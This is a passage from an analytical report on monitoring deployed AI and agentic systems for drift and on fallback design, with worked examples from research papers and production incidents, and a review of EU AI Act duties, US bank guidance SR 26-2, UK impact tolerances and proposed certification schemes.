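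The paper's two worked examples show the limits of relying on a single measure. In the first, an attacker makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just below the $5,000 limit for a second approval. The mix of tool calls barely changes, with a divergence of about 0.002 bits, but a rule about sequences blocks the fifth transfer. As stated, the rule applies when at least three transfers together reach the limit, so the system should have blocked the third.

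In the second example, a loan agent gradually blocks more applicants from a minority group. A composite index combines drift, fairness and stability with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After 300 applications, the index is projected to reach zero in another 1,219, but fairness alone would breach its limit after only 181 more. The index gives a longer estimate because it combines the failing fairness component with two healthy ones. Marín and Chaudhary call this estimate conservative, but it is dangerous because it overstates the time left. Forecasting each component separately, which they suggest as an extension, would avoid this error.

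All the figures in these examples follow from assumed inputs. The researchers provide software but leave measuring detection rates, false alarms and delays to future work.

### Normal service metrics, worse decisions

*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes failures in production systems that process around a billion events a day. During three of these failures, the usual measures of service stayed normal.

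| Fault | What looked normal | What went wrong | How staff found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A profile service timed out, and the system used old or default values | Logs showed no failures | Wrong approvals for one group of requests | They compared tool delays with changes in decisions |
| Heavy load triggered a switch to partial data and a simpler model | Response times met the target, and few requests failed | Decisions became more generic and sometimes wrong | They compared slow periods with measures such as how often people overruled decisions |
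| The first step confused a client with a near-duplicate | Every step passed its own checks | Later steps applied risk rules to the wrong client | They noticed unusual decisions after several days |

Pandey, an independent researcher, names no companies and gives no figures from these systems, so outsiders can't check the accounts. The experiments use synthetic data. In one, the share of incomplete tool responses rises from 4% to 58%, while accuracy falls only from 87% to 84%. Pandey's monitor raises an alarm when the share reaches 22% and accuracy is still 86%. But Pandey set the accuracy figures in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how much real decisions would worsen.

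The cases suggest that tools should label old or incomplete data, so that the agent can refuse to approve a request when a critical field is missing. Without the label, repeated runs would all read the same outdated profile and probably agree on the wrong answer.

In the second case, the fallback caused the harm. Slow responses triggered a switch to a simpler model, which had less information but was still allowed to make the same decisions. This kept responses fast but did not protect the quality of the decisions. A staged fallback would have let the simpler model decide only clear cases and queued the rest. Some services also route a request to another model when a content classifier flags it, but that switch is triggered by the request's content rather than by drift.

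Thresholds depend on the model, so the operator should measure a substitute model's normal readings before the substitute is needed. In Mehta's tests, Llama used an average of 4.2 different action sequences in ten runs of the same task, while Claude used 2.3. The operator should also check that the substitute doesn't depend on the tool that has failed.

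## Legal and supervisory rules on monitoring and fallback

Operators in banking and health care mostly decide for themselves how much drift to tolerate. The EU's AI Act will require them to monitor high-risk systems and to stop using dangerous ones, but it sets no limit on drift. US bank supervisors have issued guidance that asks each bank to choose its own limits, but they do not enforce it.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

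The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own credit model has both roles. Four articles deal with drift and fallback.

| Article | Duty | Left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can notice anomalies, override outputs and bring the system to a halt in a safe state | When to stop the system |
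| 15 | The provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life and declare the accuracy in the instructions | The level of accuracy, and whether to have a backup |
| 26 | The deployer must monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities | How to monitor, and how much evidence justifies suspension |
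| 72 | The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life | Metrics, frequency and thresholds |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust, but doesn't require them. Deployers can compare live results with the declared accuracy, although the Act doesn't specify how far live accuracy may fall below it.

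Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, human overseers must be able to notice anomalies. To notice drift, they need statistics computed over many cases as well as the individual decisions. A stop function also needs a defined safe state, which for a loan system can simply be a queue of waiting applications.

Article 26 provides for use and suspension but no level in between. It is uncertain whether a monitoring reading that moves the invented lender to level 2 would also oblige it to suspend the model. A provider can add intermediate levels by writing them into the instructions for use, which deployers must follow. For banks and other regulated financial firms, following the governance rules of EU financial law satisfies the monitoring duty in Article 26.

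### Dates and standards after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed Articles 14, 15 and 26, without rewording them, to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The sensitive uses include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

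In practice, the monitoring duty in Article 72 probably starts only on the later dates set by the amendment. The amendment didn't postpone Article 72 itself, but the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems apply from those dates. The amendment also replaced the planned binding template for monitoring plans with guidance that includes a voluntary one. The European Commission must publish this guidance by 2 September 2027, three months before the first postponed duties apply. One reason the European Union gives for making the template voluntary is that providers can then adapt monitoring to their own organisation.

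Systems already on the market on the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exemption could discourage providers from repairing a drifting model, because significantly redesigning it would require them to meet every requirement, including a conformity assessment. It is unclear whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

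Cars and aircraft have their own product laws, such as UN Regulation No. 157 for lane keeping, so the four articles don't apply to them directly. The amendment moved machinery into this group. New machinery rules, due by 2 August 2028, must reflect Articles 14, 15 and 72. They need not reflect Article 26, so they may not oblige a warehouse to suspend a robot whose AI is drifting, though workplace safety law still might.

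Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, should supply the technical detail. Providers that follow them are presumed to comply with the law. Delays to these standards were one reason for the new dates, and they left providers with no harmonised drift threshold to follow in July 2026. The finished standards may describe how to choose and document a threshold instead of giving a number.

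### Guidance for US banks

US banks have received new guidance but few firm obligations. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. It replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

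Under SR 26-2, ongoing monitoring means checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or markets change. The bank also compares the model's outputs with real outcomes. If errors persist outside the bank's performance thresholds, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. Another option is an overlay, a correction to the model's output, such as raising every applicant's odds of default after the overall default rate rises. The bank's policy determines which response it chooses.

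These responses all correct the model or its output, but none reduces the model's authority in the meantime. The guidance does mention limiting a model's use, but as a precaution when a bank has to use a model before validating it. A bank could reasonably treat a drifting model the same way, since the earlier validation no longer reflects the bank's current customers. The guidance may not cover the fallback, because it excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The invented lender's level 4 rule could be one of these.

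SR 26-2 sets no drift limits, so the PSI bands of 0.10 and 0.25 remain a convention. The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model risk management breaks the law or leads to unsafe or unsound practices.

The principles also apply to models that a bank buys. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which reprints the same text, recommends monitoring such models and comparing their outputs with outcomes, even when the vendor doesn't disclose the code.

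SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the supervisors consider them new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a scorecard that estimates default risk, but not an agent that reads the applicant's documents and writes the recommendation, although a mistake by either can lead to the same bad loan. The bank's general risk management has to cover the agent. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the guidance, announced a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models. It also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

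### Tolerances for inaccurate service

UK financial regulators start from the service instead of the model. A firm must identify its important services, set an impact tolerance for each (the maximum disruption it can accept), and stay within that tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, objects that this approach is designed for outages, whereas a credit model can answer every application on time while its estimates get steadily worse.

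Shelby proposes that firms also state how inaccurate a service may become before it counts as failed. They would monitor drift, test the model on cases with known answers, and set thresholds that trigger a fallback. According to Shelby, impact tolerances can already cover the extent of a disruption as well as its duration, so a firm could probably adopt an accuracy limit without waiting for new rules.

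The proposal contains no worked figures, so suppose a bank's AI system screens 5,000 card payments an hour and blocks those that look fraudulent. It normally blocks ten genuine payments an hour, or 0.2% of all payments. The bank tolerates a two-hour outage, in which 10,000 payments would fail. It could count the service as failed once drift has blocked 10,000 genuine payments beyond the normal number.

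| Payments blocked by mistake | Additional mistakes per hour | Time until 10,000 additional mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 10 days |
| 2% | 90 | 4.6 days |
| 5% | 240 | 42 hours |
| 20% | 990 | 10 hours |

None of these cases would reach a limit that counts only outages. Switching to the fallback takes time, so the bank should start the switch well before 10,000 mistakes. If it starts at 2,500, an error rate of 5% triggers the fallback after about ten hours, and a rate of 1% after two and a half days.

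This limit covers only genuine payments that the model blocks, so a model that let every payment through would meet it. The bank therefore also needs a limit on missed fraud, which is harder to apply because some disputes take months to settle.

Shelby argues that a fallback on paper is not a safeguard unless the firm staffs and practises it, and calls one without the necessary staff and skills "fictional". Suppose the bank's fallback is an older set of rules that refers 3% of payments, or 150 an hour, to staff who need four minutes to check each one. This takes ten people working without a pause. If the bank has kept only six, they can check 90 payments an hour, and after ten hours 600 payments are waiting. In one of Shelby's own examples, a firm replaces its rule-based transaction monitoring with a model and then scraps the rules, which leaves it with no fallback.

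Shelby's examples illustrate the method but do not test it. Shelby also acknowledges that firms will find it much harder to monitor a model they access only through an outside provider, which may change the version without notice.

### Authorisations that lapse

With an accuracy tolerance, the firm still decides when its own service has failed. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, would hand this decision to outside authorities. Every high-risk system would need a digital certificate for a specific use in a specific jurisdiction. The certificate depends on five scores from 0 to 100: risk (R), alignment with human goals and rules (A), effects on third parties (E), human control (C) and the quality of records (T). The authority approves the system if

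min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ,

where τ is the required minimum. With a minimum of 70, a system with scores of 95, 90, 88, 92 and 64 would fail, because strong scores can't offset a weak one. There is a problem with the definitions, however. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, so a high score should count against a system, yet the formula demands a high score. The scales for risk and third-party effects would have to run in reverse, with 100 for the least harm.

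Certificates expire after a fixed time, and an authority can suspend or revoke one earlier, for example after a serious incident or when the system changes beyond its approved scope. Suppose a hospital's certificate covers a sepsis model on wards where at most 5% of patients have a viral respiratory infection. If a pandemic raises that share to 30%, the certificate lapses, even if nobody has shown that the alerts are wrong. The hospital would then have to prove that the model still works, which is safer than waiting for evidence of failure.

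But the wards would lose their alerts at once. Saparning allows approval with conditions, such as a human veto over every decision, and this could serve as an intermediate level. The proposal doesn't describe an automatic move to such a level, or what should replace a suspended system. False alarms would also suspend working systems. If 1,000 hospitals hold certificates, and a monthly drift check with a 1% false alarm rate can suspend them, about ten working systems will lose authorisation every month. Saparning expects insurers to enforce the scheme by refusing to cover uncertified systems, but reports no pilot.

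### Numerical limits in rules

Saparning argues for numerical limits because descriptive rules don't settle whether a system may operate. An organisation can follow the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's entire AI risk framework and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital. Numerical limits also make operators easier to compare. If every lender had to act when actual defaults exceeded expected ones by 25%, a supervisor could check compliance without arguing about what "appropriate" accuracy means. UN Regulation No. 157 can be checked in this way, since a test engineer can time the ten seconds between the transition demand and the start of braking, but it sets no numerical limit for model drift.

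A single numerical limit suits lenders less well than it suits braking distances, which follow the same physics for every manufacturer. Suppose the limit is 25% more defaults than expected. A small lender that expects 40 defaults a month would exceed it by chance about once in 20 months, even if borrowers default independently. A large lender that expects 4,000 would almost never exceed it by chance, but could have 900 more defaults than expected and remain within the limit. The Federal Reserve likewise warns that practices effective at one bank may be ineffective at another. According to Shelby, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority rejects AI-specific rules because the technology changes within months. Regulators may also lack the evidence to choose a number. In 2025 the FDA was still asking what prompts users to evaluate an AI device more closely.

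A legal limit also gives operators a reason to improve the measured figure instead of the system. A lender with a PSI limit could merge its bins, which lowers the index even if its customers haven't changed. A lender with a limit on unexpected defaults could inflate its predicted defaults so that actual defaults look low in comparison. Saparning acknowledges the problem and suggests several separate scores, evidence for each, and thresholds that regulators can tighten once they notice manipulation. Separate scores make manipulation harder, but changing the thresholds often would make results from different years less comparable.

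As a compromise, rules could let each firm choose its own threshold but require it to register that threshold in advance, along with the expected false alarm rate and the action that follows a breach. Supervisors could then check whether the firm acted when it crossed the threshold. UK impact tolerances already work partly this way. Because a firm could still choose a lenient threshold, supervisors would also need the power to reject it. SR 26-2 gives them no such power, so a US bank would face action over a lenient threshold only if it broke the law or led to unsafe or unsound practices.
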